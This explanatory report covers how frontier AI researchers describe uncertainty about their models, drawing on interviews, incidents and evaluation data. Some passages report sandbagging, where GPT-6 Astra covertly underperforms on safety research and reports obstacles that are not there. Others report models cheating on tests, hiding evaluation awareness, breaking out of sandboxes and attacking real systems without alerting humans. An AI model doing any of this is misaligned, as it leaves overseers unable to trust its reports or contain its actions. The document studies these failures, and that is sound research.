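# How researchers at frontier AI companies describe uncertainty, stakes and moral strain in their work

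## The companies, the people and the kinds of evidence

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) apply the term only to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their list includes no Chinese developers, and other writers use the term more broadly.

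Some people who build and test models at these companies say that they do not know how the next model will behave, that the outcome could be wonderful or catastrophic, and that their own part in it troubles them. The strength of these remarks as evidence depends on who made them, who was listening and what the speaker stood to lose.

### From training to release

A model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, engineers feed the network an enormous amount of text and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. A large run takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. According to *Between Hype and History*, an American Affairs review essay on interviews with the industry's leaders, developers invest in such runs because models improve predictably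 with greater size, more training data and more computing power. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. Asked why they hold, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered "we still don't know". Scaling laws also predict only a model's average error, not which skills it will gain.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something people can use. Staff train the model further on examples of good answers, human ratings and tasks with checkable results. Contractors do much of the rating and sorting. Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI for years, describes Mophat Okinyi, who worked in Kenya for the outsourcing firm Sama. By her account, he had a quota of 15,000 pieces of text a month, much of it sexual, so that OpenAI could build a filter. Hao puts the pay for such work at $2 an hour and says the work broke the people who did it. Researchers' testimony rarely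 includes these workers, and none of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed did such work.

Evaluation comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, test what the model can do, whether it could help someone cause serious harm and how it behaves under pressure. Company leaders then decide whether to release it to everyone, offer it to a few customers or keep it in-house. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4. Employees may therefore be familiar with a model before the public has heard of it, and their contracts forbid them to discuss it until then.

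### Who works there

Capabilities researchers make models able to do more. Safety researchers try to make models behave as intended, or to limit the harm they can do. Policy staff write rules for use and deal with governments, and product staff turn models into something customers will pay for. Some teams, such as Anthropic's societal impacts team, fit none of these labels well. The journalist Hayden Field profiled that team for The Verge in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025).

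Capabilities and safety work overlap more than job titles suggest. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), argues that alignment researchers advanced the frontier so much that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. Training on human ratings, for example, made models both better behaved and far easier to sell. Taken literally, the claim goes too far, since testing whether a model will help make a weapon is a different job from making the model faster. But the overlap does affect how to read a safety researcher's unease, which may be about the effects of their own work as well as a colleague's.

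Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little human help. Each generation would do the research better than the one before, so progress could speed up without more human researchers. According to American Affairs, the leading companies openly aim to "close the loop" in this way.

### What staff may say, and to whom

Employees of these companies sign confidentiality terms, as employees of most technology companies do. The terms cover unreleased models, internal results and plans. A researcher can tell a journalist that a recent result was frightening but not what it was, so outsiders hear the alarm without the evidence they need to judge it.

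A non-disparagement clause goes further and forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree to a lifelong clause of this kind, and that anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would drop the practice and released most former employees from the clause. The old terms may have affected what people who left before then said about the company, and whether they spoke publicly at all.

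Even without such a clause, researchers have a financial interest in what they say, because frontier companies pay them partly in shares. This gives them a motive to reassure people about the technology, but also to describe it as enormously powerful, since that attracts investors and a warning that a product might transform the world can also advertise it. Knowing that a researcher holds shares is therefore not enough to tell whether a statement is biased toward reassurance or toward exaggerating the technology's power.

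Anonymity helps, but the field is small. American Affairs notes that many researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and a handful of rivals know one another and came through the same university programmes and house parties, and that all seven of Anthropic's founders once worked at OpenAI. A turn of phrase can therefore identify a speaker, so careful interviewers obscure identifying details. Field and colleagues' table of participants gives the same description for all seven people then working at frontier companies: "Research Scientist" at a "Frontier AI Company". This protects them, but it also prevents readers from comparing, say, Anthropic's staff with Meta's.

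Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science venues publish. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes their introduction. Their argument is about papers, but a researcher who cannot publish a criticism may still voice it to an interviewer.

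### The kinds of source

Academic interview samples depend on whom the interviewers invite and who accepts. Field and colleagues approached 182 researchers and interviewed 25, about 14%, for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through their own contacts and earlier interviewees' recommendations. Only seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company, and four others had left one. Participants risked little because they could skip questions and review their quotations before publication.

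With this many refusals, the interviews can only loosely show how common a view was among everyone invited. A view that 20 of the 25 interviewees expressed could be held by as few as 11% of the people invited or as many as 97%, depending on the 157 who did not take part. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, includes another warning that applies to most studies of this type. If seven respondents raised a view, the other ten did not necessarily reject it, because the conversation may never have reached it. The interviewer also admits to choosing people partly because they were easy to reach, and everyone approached already took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. David Krueger, a co-author of the 2026 study, was among the 17. Interviews are good at showing why people expect what they do and where they hesitate.

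Qureshi describes how the journalist Jasmine Sun gathers material more informally, by going to the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI scene and interviewing people off the record. Sun calls this an "anthropology of disruption". The method resembles ethnography, the long first-hand observation of a group, but lacks some of its safeguards. A university ethnographer normally needs an ethics board's approval and the participants' consent, and keeps field notes that examiners can question. An off-the-record source risks very little and may speak more freely than others, but readers cannot check a quotation or learn how many people said the same thing. They depend entirely on the writer's judgement of what was typical.

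Reporters' evidence depends mainly on whether the company gave them access. A journalist with permission meets the people the company puts forward, while one without it meets people willing to break the rules, often because they have a grievance. Employees who appear under their own names, as in Hayden Field's profile, also know that their managers will read the piece. What they say may well be sincere, but it is the kind of worry a person can voice publicly and still keep working at the company.

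Executives also speak in long recorded interviews. *The Scaling Era*, a 2025 book reviewed in American Affairs, draws on more than one hundred conversations from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with leaders and researchers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The reviewer argues that the guests' disagreements are evidence against hype, since mere hype would sound more uniform. This argument is only partly convincing, because the guests disagree about dates and dangers but nearly all share the premise that the technology is momentous, a premise that serves their companies. The reviewer concedes that the book leaves out Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, two prominent doubters of the current approach, and describes it as a community talking to itself.

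Companies also study their own employees, as Anthropic has done. An employer has the staff list, can reach people outsiders can't, and can compare what they report with records of their work. But the employer also picks the questions and decides whether to publish the answers, and respondents know their employer will read them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of practice for the field, would have researchers declare any access that an independent team would lack when trying to repeat the work. Nearly every in-house study of staff would need such a declaration, because nobody else can run it.

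Surveys reach far more people, but in less depth. The organisers choose whom to contact, and anonymous respondents take almost no risk by answering but also gain nothing. The large contact lists seldom consist of company staff. The AI Impacts survey, for example, contacts authors at leading machine-learning conferences, and its 1,714 respondents gave a median forecast of 2047 for human-level AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* compares this with two forecasting sites whose users gave 2031 and 2032. The three questions had different wording, but a gap of about fifteen years is a good reason not to treat any one group as "the experts", or as representative of the people inside five companies.

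The signers of a public statement select themselves. Organisers write the text, as with the Pacing the Frontier statement, and each person decides whether to sign. Signing can annoy an employer, but it can also raise a person's standing among colleagues who agree. A signature proves that someone was willing to endorse the text in public, but not that they would have written it themselves, so comments attached to signatures are often more informative than the signatures. An absent name proves very little, since the person may have disagreed, been afraid or never opened the email.

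Resignation letters come from the smallest group of all. Their writers have already given up a salary and perhaps some equity, which makes their statements more credible. But they may also be launching a new organisation or explaining an awkward exit, and they are writing for an audience. A letter can therefore establish the reason a person wants to give for leaving. Colleagues who had the same doubts but stayed don't write such letters, so this evidence leaves them out.

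### Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*

The largest interview-based account of one frontier company is Hao's *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI published in May 2025. In *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview with Hao, Hendrix (2025) read out the counts as 300 interviews with around 260 people. Of these people, 90 were current or former OpenAI executives and 40 were current or former staff of Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. The host of another podcast, Downstream, attributed 150 of the interviews to the 90 people from OpenAI, describing them as past and present employees. The Nation (2025) gives "more than 90" executives and employees. These figures are broadly consistent, but if they were exact, the 170 people from outside OpenAI would have shared 150 interviews. Either the numbers are rounded or Hao met some people in groups.

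Hao also had company memos and Slack messages, which allow a reader to check people's memories against written records. The published counts don't separate the 90 into people still at OpenAI and people who had left. That matters because the two groups face different risks and may hold different grudges.

OpenAI declined to cooperate with the book, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, would not speak to Hao. Relations had been easier when Hao reported an earlier, critical profile for MIT Technology Review, spending three days in OpenAI's office and conducting nearly three dozen interviews. According to a passage from that profile reproduced in the forum thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, many sources insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. The later book rests largely on people who spoke without the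 company's approval.

The book also argues that AI companies behave like colonial empires, and Hao chose material to develop that thesis. A reader may doubt the comparison with the East India Company and still believe an employee's account of a meeting. In November 2025 Hao acknowledged that a unit error had inflated the book's figure for the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of 1,000. The mistake has no bearing on the interviews, but it is a reason to prefer the passages that are supported by a document.

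### The missing ethnography

Bruno Latour, the French sociologist, spent nearly two years in a biology laboratory at the Salk Institute in the 1970s, watching how its scientists turned measurements into facts. No independent social scientist appears to have published anything comparable from inside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This is a serious gap because interviews record what people say about their work, and only an observer who stays for months can see whether those who voice dread to colleagues also argue for delays in meetings.

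The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, ran a fellowship that placed philosophers, anthropologists and artists in AI laboratories, including one shared by New York University and Facebook AI Research, to work daily beside engineers. The fellows' task was to find philosophical questions in the engineers' work, above all about what it means to be human, not to ask how the engineers felt about it. In Quartz's *Why tech companies need philosophers*, a member of the same programme describes spending two years urging Google, Facebook, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI to hire philosophers. A philosopher employed by a company has access to it but is no longer independent of it. The same doubt applies to Tobias Rees, whom Gardels introduces in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* as a philosopher with experience in Google's engineering labs.

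*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) draws on 12 weeks of fieldwork by a researcher who joined a team building a language-model system, took part in its meetings and recorded how it made decisions. The study concerns the role of outside experts in design, and 12 weeks is short for anthropological fieldwork, but it shows that a development team can tolerate an observer. Other fieldworkers have studied AI researchers without going through their companies. Kaplan's *Encoding the Future*, a Yale dissertation project with a grant from April 2024, examines how AI researchers across the San Francisco Bay Area reckon with the effects of their technology.

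The best-known work of this second sort, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), is about a community rather than a workplace. It describes an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and on the study of threats to humanity's survival. The paper examines four places where the community forms and passes on its ideas: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Scholars can study much of this without any company's permission.

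Members of the AI safety community work in industry, universities and policy organisations, and plenty of engineers at frontier companies have never belonged to it. Findings about its forums may therefore not hold inside a company such as OpenAI. Ahmed and colleagues can explain where some employees learned to think and talk about catastrophe before they were hired. They sketch a typical path, in which a computer science student reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines that outthink people, joins the forums and then takes a job building language models. Ahmed's second project, on the day-to-day practices of alignment researchers, is more directly about how people work. Ahmed presented it in a talk announced by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy.

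## Not knowing how a new model will behave

Model uncertainty is the lack of knowledge, among the people who build and test a model, about what it can do, why it does it and how it will act outside tests. It differs from ordinary risk, where people know the odds, a distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A motor insurer cannot tell which of its customers will crash this year, but it can set prices using records of millions of drivers. A company about to release a new model has no such records, because nobody has used that model before. A researcher who says "we don't know what it will do" usually means that nobody can state the odds, not that the odds are bad. The same researcher may also doubt their own part in the work, but that is a separate concern.

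Staff use much the same words for four kinds of uncertainty. They may not know what a model from a larger training run will be able to do, why a finished model gives the answers it gives, whether it will behave in use as it did in tests, or what other people will do with it. These uncertainties call for different remedies. Better tools might one day explain a model's answers, for example, but no tool for examining a model can reveal what someone intends to do with it.

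### What a larger training run will be able to do

Scaling laws do not forecast particular skills, so staff find out what a new model can do by testing it after training. They are often fairly sure that it will be better than the last one but unsure at what. Logan Graham leads the red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) around Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected partners use its Mythos Preview model to search their software for flaws. In The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Graham predicts that within a year Mythos "will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. Seven months after the preview, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said it roughly doubled the previous version's discovery metrics, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking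 behavior* (2026).

Outside testers have had the same trouble. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest test of hacking skill. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it, and that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. The institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". When a model passes every item on a test, its examiners learn only that its ability exceeds what the test can measure, and they have to build a harder one while the developer trains the next model.

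A high score can also mislead. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat by exploiting the task or its surroundings instead of solving the problem as set. The models did not reliably admit this when testers asked. So when a model finishes a hard task, testers still have to find out whether it has the skill or cheated.

### Why a model gives the answers it gives

The best-known admission of this kind of ignorance came in 2023, when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals of its own and was using them to choose its outputs. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, treat that answer as the root of nearly all their interviewees' fears. They wrote the paper for an MIT course after emailing 143 early signers of the open letter that called for a six-month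 pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Thirty-seven contributed, and 21 of those agreed to talk. The paper calls Bubeck a senior OpenAI employee, but he worked at Microsoft Research at the time and had led a study of an early version of GPT-4 there. He had tested the model at length but had not trained it. The paper also got the remark from Russell, who had signed the letter and had good reason to repeat it. These caveats don't make the remark untrue, and people much closer to the training of later models have continued to say similar things.

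Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by September 2026 every frontier company had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told Axios that developers cannot design specific behaviours as programmers do in traditional software and are instead "sort of growing it". The teams do interpretability research, which examines a network's internal workings directly and not just its answers. Google DeepMind compares its tools to a microscope and uses them to look for cases where the reasoning a model writes out does not match its internal state.

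The fullest portrait of people doing this work is Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*, published in The New Yorker in February 2026. Lewis-Kraus, a staff writer at the magazine, spent months reporting inside Anthropic (Texas Public Radio, 2026). He describes researchers who examine Claude's artificial neurons and run it through psychology experiments. He also draws on Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, who observes that most people react to talking machines as either fans or debunkers and suggests accepting not knowing instead.

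One of the company's experiments shows how hard it can be to predict a model's behaviour in everyday work. Staff put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small office shop, with a starting balance and an instruction to make a profit. Employees invented discount codes and Claudius honoured them. It sent payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. During a quarrel with Andon Labs, which restocked the shelves, it said it had visited the firm's office in person, at the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. A run of orders for tungsten cubes ended in an accidental fire sale that cut the shop's net worth by 17% in a day. Nobody had programmed these errors, and knowing about them gave the staff little help in predicting the next one.

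Employees found the shop very funny. They asked it for medieval weapons and kept the cubes on their desks. A researcher can therefore have no idea why a model does something and still feel curiosity or delight, so the dread in other accounts must have some further cause, such as a more capable model or a more serious task. Lewis-Kraus's restricted access limits what we can conclude from this. Anthropic closed all but two of its ten floors to outsiders, and on the first visit someone escorted the reporter even to the bathroom.

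In a later case, OpenAI researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra doing poor work on safety research, according to the company's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Astra added needless preliminary steps, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. The researchers then built matched coding tasks that differed only in their description. Astra completed about 16% of the hidden checklist items when the task was described as capabilities research and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved this way, and OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly did not flag Astra's behavior.

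The numbers are clear enough, but their explanation is in dispute. Marcus Williams, who worked on the finding, thinks the simplest reading is that the model treats such tasks as suspect and avoids them without openly refusing. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which supports his reading. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, took the same result as a sign that the developers have no idea what is going on inside their system. Their views are closer than they seem, since Williams also concedes that the team did not establish a motive. He argues that hidden underperformance slows safety research whatever the motive. Soares adds that developers should back off when a model surprises them in this way. Measuring the behaviour more precisely would not settle the disagreement over whether to do so.

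### Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Companies defend their release decisions mostly by pointing to tests, so this gap matters more than the others to the people who sign off on a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, concedes that staff rely on proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet. It describes three: running fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring the model at work inside the company, and using other AI agents to try to provoke it into misbehaving. All three can miss things. Fixed tasks go stale, monitoring catches only what the monitors can recognise, and a failure may be too rare to turn up in either.

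A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Tests use invented companies, fake files and artificial obstacles, and a capable model can spot the inconsistencies. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look plainly artificial to the next. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much evaluation awareness in an early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that its testers doubted they could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In a September 2026 post quoted by Axios, Evan Hubinger, who runs Anthropic's team for stress-testing alignment, wrote that such auditing "is starting to get really hard".

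### A worked example

Suppose a company gives a new model 1,000 trials of a task and the model never does the harmful thing the testers are looking for. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. Statisticians conventionally reject a value of *p* as too high if it would produce so clean a result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^1000 equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003, so the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, the 95% upper bound. The rule of three gives almost the same answer by dividing three by the number of clean trials.

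The true failure rate could well be zero, but the result is also compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures if people used the model ten million times. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the company would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

So far, the model is like the insurer's drivers: the testers didn't know how it would behave, but trials let them estimate the odds, or at least a limit on them. This required assuming that the trials were a fair sample of real use, an assumption that fails if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

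Suppose the model in the example does the same and, as the worst case, behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Then only 40 of the 1,000 trials show how it behaves when it does not suspect one. Solving (1 − *p*)^40 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 7.2% on its failure rate in those conditions. Over ten million such uses, that could mean up to about 720,000 failures.

| Share of trials set aside | Clean trials that still count | 95% upper bound on failures | Failures allowed in ten million uses |
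|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30,000 |
| 43% | 570 | 0.52% | about 52,000 |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% | about 720,000 |

The middle row uses a narrower measure from Anthropic, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's investigators looked inside Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audits, and in 43% of the transcripts a judging model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. This measure is closer to what the calculation needs, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without those, a reader cannot tell which row of the table applies.

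A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. OpenAI found that some models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the intuition that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. Its researchers suspect that this depends on what each model takes the test to be about. For example, a model that treats a scenario as a puzzle to solve may treat a warning sign as part of the puzzle, in which case the test would overstate the danger. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI concludes that the tests are still somewhat useful for comparing models, even where the absolute rates are inaccurate.

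Anthropic's figures allow a rough check of how much of its models' good behaviour comes from suspecting a test. Its staff ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, where most tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Test awareness, at least as Anthropic measures it, can hardly explain the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. They scored 35% and 36% on one measure of test awareness from Anthropic's audits, yet Mythos 5.1 broke out more than six times as often. The comparison is loose because the awareness scores don't come from the sandbox scenarios, and Anthropic says the greater suspicion in its newest models makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

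Testers who look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning may also miss it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how researchers used interpretability tools to find that an earlier Mythos model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace of this in its reasoning. Some of the 40 trials in the example that showed no suspicion might therefore have involved hidden suspicion. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's pre-release testing, that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute anticipated.

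### What other people will do with the model

A company could in principle understand a model perfectly and still not know how people will use it. Yu-Ting Kuo, who founded two AI groups at Microsoft and left in 2021, gave Struckman and Kupiec an example. In 2015 his team released an early open-source facial recognition system and was excited to put the technology in everyone's hands. The system worked as its builders intended, but Kuo said "we did not anticipate" that government agencies would use it to harm citizens, and he regretted it.

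Researchers can also overestimate a model's risks. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear that people would use it to spread disinformation. Its own study found that people could adapt the model for misuse, but found no strong evidence that they had yet done so. Staff who make these decisions have to guess how strangers will use a model, and they see how people use it only if they release it.

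Companies usually respond by limiting who can do what with a model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, while organisations that want the less restricted Mythos 5.2 must generally apply for access. Checking applicants removes some of the uncertainty about who will use the model. Graham's main warning, however, was that another developer might release an equally capable model openly or with no safeguards, and Anthropic's checks would not cover that model's users.

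Sam Altman described this gap most broadly in September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when he wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Hubinger's complaint about auditing is better evidence of uncertainty, because it admits a weakness in his own work, while Altman's sentence appeared in a product preview.

### Reactions to the summer 2026 incidents

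In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that models under test had gone beyond their assigned tasks and acted on real outside systems, as CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* and AISI (2026) describe. For staff, the gap between test and use appeared in an unexpected form, because the models were already affecting real systems during testing.

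The details of how models behaved surprised some of the people who knew the field best. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, had expected the agents in OpenAI's largest incident, the attack on the software platform Hugging Face, to be more selfish and to inform on one another. Instead, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), they cooperated and none alerted a human. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the incident at OpenAI's invitation and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure reflects how alarming Cotra found the evidence and is not a measured probability.

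David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's releases, was not at all surprised. In an essay explaining his resignation, he called such incidents typical of the industry because people in it work so quickly and loosely. He wanted frontier companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of backup so that a single, inevitable human error does not lead to catastrophe. In his view, companies lacked knowledge about how to organise themselves as well as about their models, and other industries already had some of that organisational knowledge. This account comes from MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), a Russian retelling of a report in The Guardian.

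Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September. He said his worry came from seeing firsthand how quickly the systems improved. "We don't yet know how to safely control them," he told NPR, adding that nobody knew whether researchers would solve the problem in time. Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

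There is less reporting on the mood among staff who stayed and said nothing in public. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Dan Shipper describes "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers, because the problem seemed older and more widespread than they had first thought. Shipper runs a separate company, Every, so his remark is hearsay, but it is consistent with OpenAI's decisions to slow its most advanced training to strengthen security and to pause parts of its work on Astra before releasing it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a similar response. Its testers stopped their riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of their work around the start of October, once they had tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran.

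Investigation did not remove the uncertainty, and the agents' motives, which varied, often stayed unclear. METR and Redwood Research had six days with limited OpenAI records, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

The researchers who investigated AISI's own incident had more time and could rerun the events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the AISI test as a simulation. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its human targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked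 in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This complicates the worked example, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its good behaviour weaker evidence but, by their argument, does not excuse its bad behaviour.

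### The certainty trough

Nearly everyone quoted so far works on models directly or studies them closely. Their doubts resemble a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. MacKenzie asked how sure different people were that the missiles would hit their targets. The engineers and scientists who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement went into them and were fairly uncertain. People committed to the missile programme who used the figures without producing them were much more confident. Outsiders who distrusted the programme, or who favoured a rival weapon such as the bomber, were also uncertain. Plotted against distance from the work, uncertainty starts high, dips and then rises, and the dip is called the certainty trough.

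Missile engineers faced a similar gap between test and use. The United States fired its test missiles across the Pacific towards Kwajalein Atoll, but in a war its missiles would have flown over the Arctic. Critics asked whether accuracy on one path guaranteed accuracy on the other. AI evaluators also have to ask whether test results will hold in use, with the added difficulty that a model, unlike a missile, may recognise that it is being tested.

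Several accounts from 2026 fit the curve if it is applied to the claim that a model will behave as its makers intend. Hubinger and Williams, whose job is to examine models, are unsure. OpenAI's publicity for GPT-6 Astra, produced by people a step further from the models, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in the same week that Hubinger wrote that auditing was getting hard. Some Anthropic investors, who are committed to the technology without building it, reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, roughly as the trough predicts. Critics outside the companies, such as Kokotajlo and Soares, strongly doubt the safety claims.

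MacKenzie's trough fits other claims much worse. Graham and Coxon are confident that the next model will be far more capable, although both worked close to the models. Altman, whose job places him among the sellers, wrote that nobody fully understands the consequences. Another Anthropic investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. Outside critics can also be very sure of the danger, whereas MacKenzie's outsiders only doubted an official figure. The same person can thus be certain about one question and uncertain about another.

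The choice of speakers may also explain some of the pattern. The insiders who talk about uncertainty in these accounts mostly work in safety, interpretability or evaluation, where their job is to find reasons for doubt. The engineers who plan and run large training jobs hardly appear. They are at least as close to the technology, and they might be calmer. A fair test would ask a model's trainers, safety testers, sales staff, investors and critics the same precise question, such as the highest failure rate they think possible over its first ten million uses, and compare their answers. No published study appears to have done this.

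## How a surprising result leads researchers to imagine harm

When a model does something its makers did not expect, some are delighted and others are frightened. Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues (2025) offer the most developed explanation of the difference in *Bright and Dark Imagining*, a study of AI developers published in the Academy of Management Journal. They argue that surprises during technical work usually encourage developers to imagine a good future, while surprises among users or in conversation with people outside the field encourage them to imagine harm. They also argue that developers who imagine harm more often build limits into the system.

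### Interviews with 64 developers

Lydia Hagtvedt conducted the interviews in 2018 and 2019 for a doctorate at Boston College, speaking with 64 developers and five executives for about an hour each. She first wrote to AI organisations and to people who had recently published AI papers, then asked each interviewee to suggest colleagues, preferably ones who saw things differently. Developers were wary of outsiders who might bring bad publicity, and a colleague's introduction made them more open.

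The paper uses pseudonyms and names no employer, but it describes each one. Thirty of the 64 developers worked or studied at universities and two at research institutes. The other 32 worked for companies, including a supercomputer manufacturer, a ride-hailing firm, an enterprise software company and several start-ups. Their projects included a healthcare robot for elderly people, a tracker for long-distance lorries and software that designs games.

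Two co-authors who were new to the material coded the transcripts separately. They grouped the developers' own words, such as "terrified" or "a companion", into themes, and then grouped the themes into the theory's broad categories. This procedure, the Gioia method, is common in management research. The team noticed the two kinds of imagining first, and identified surprises as the explanation only when they went back through the transcripts to find out why people differed. Because the team developed the theory from these interviews, the interviews cannot also serve as an independent test of it.

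### From a surprise to a design decision

Technical surprises were routine. Barry had trained a neural network to predict whether a drug would bind to its target. The network's probabilities clustered around 80, 60 and 20 percent, and the clusters turned out to correspond to classes of drug, which he had not trained it to identify. He was thrilled. Eric wrote a chess program and knew everything in its code, but still could not see why it made certain moves.

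Surprises from the wider world were rarer and often came late in a project. Josh, who worked on the healthcare robot, saw fear in people's eyes at the first user test and began to put ease of use ahead of accuracy. Gabriel kept meeting Uber drivers on the way to conferences and was struck by how anxious self-driving cars made them. Ellen, a robotics professor, had thought human-level AI would be cool until a discussion of ethics in a zoologist's course changed her mind. The change was gradual for others. Adam, a research scientist at the ride-hailing firm, described being influenced by a policy fellowship, some rethinking of how his systems were rewarded, and Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a celebrated scientist helps bring about the end of the world.

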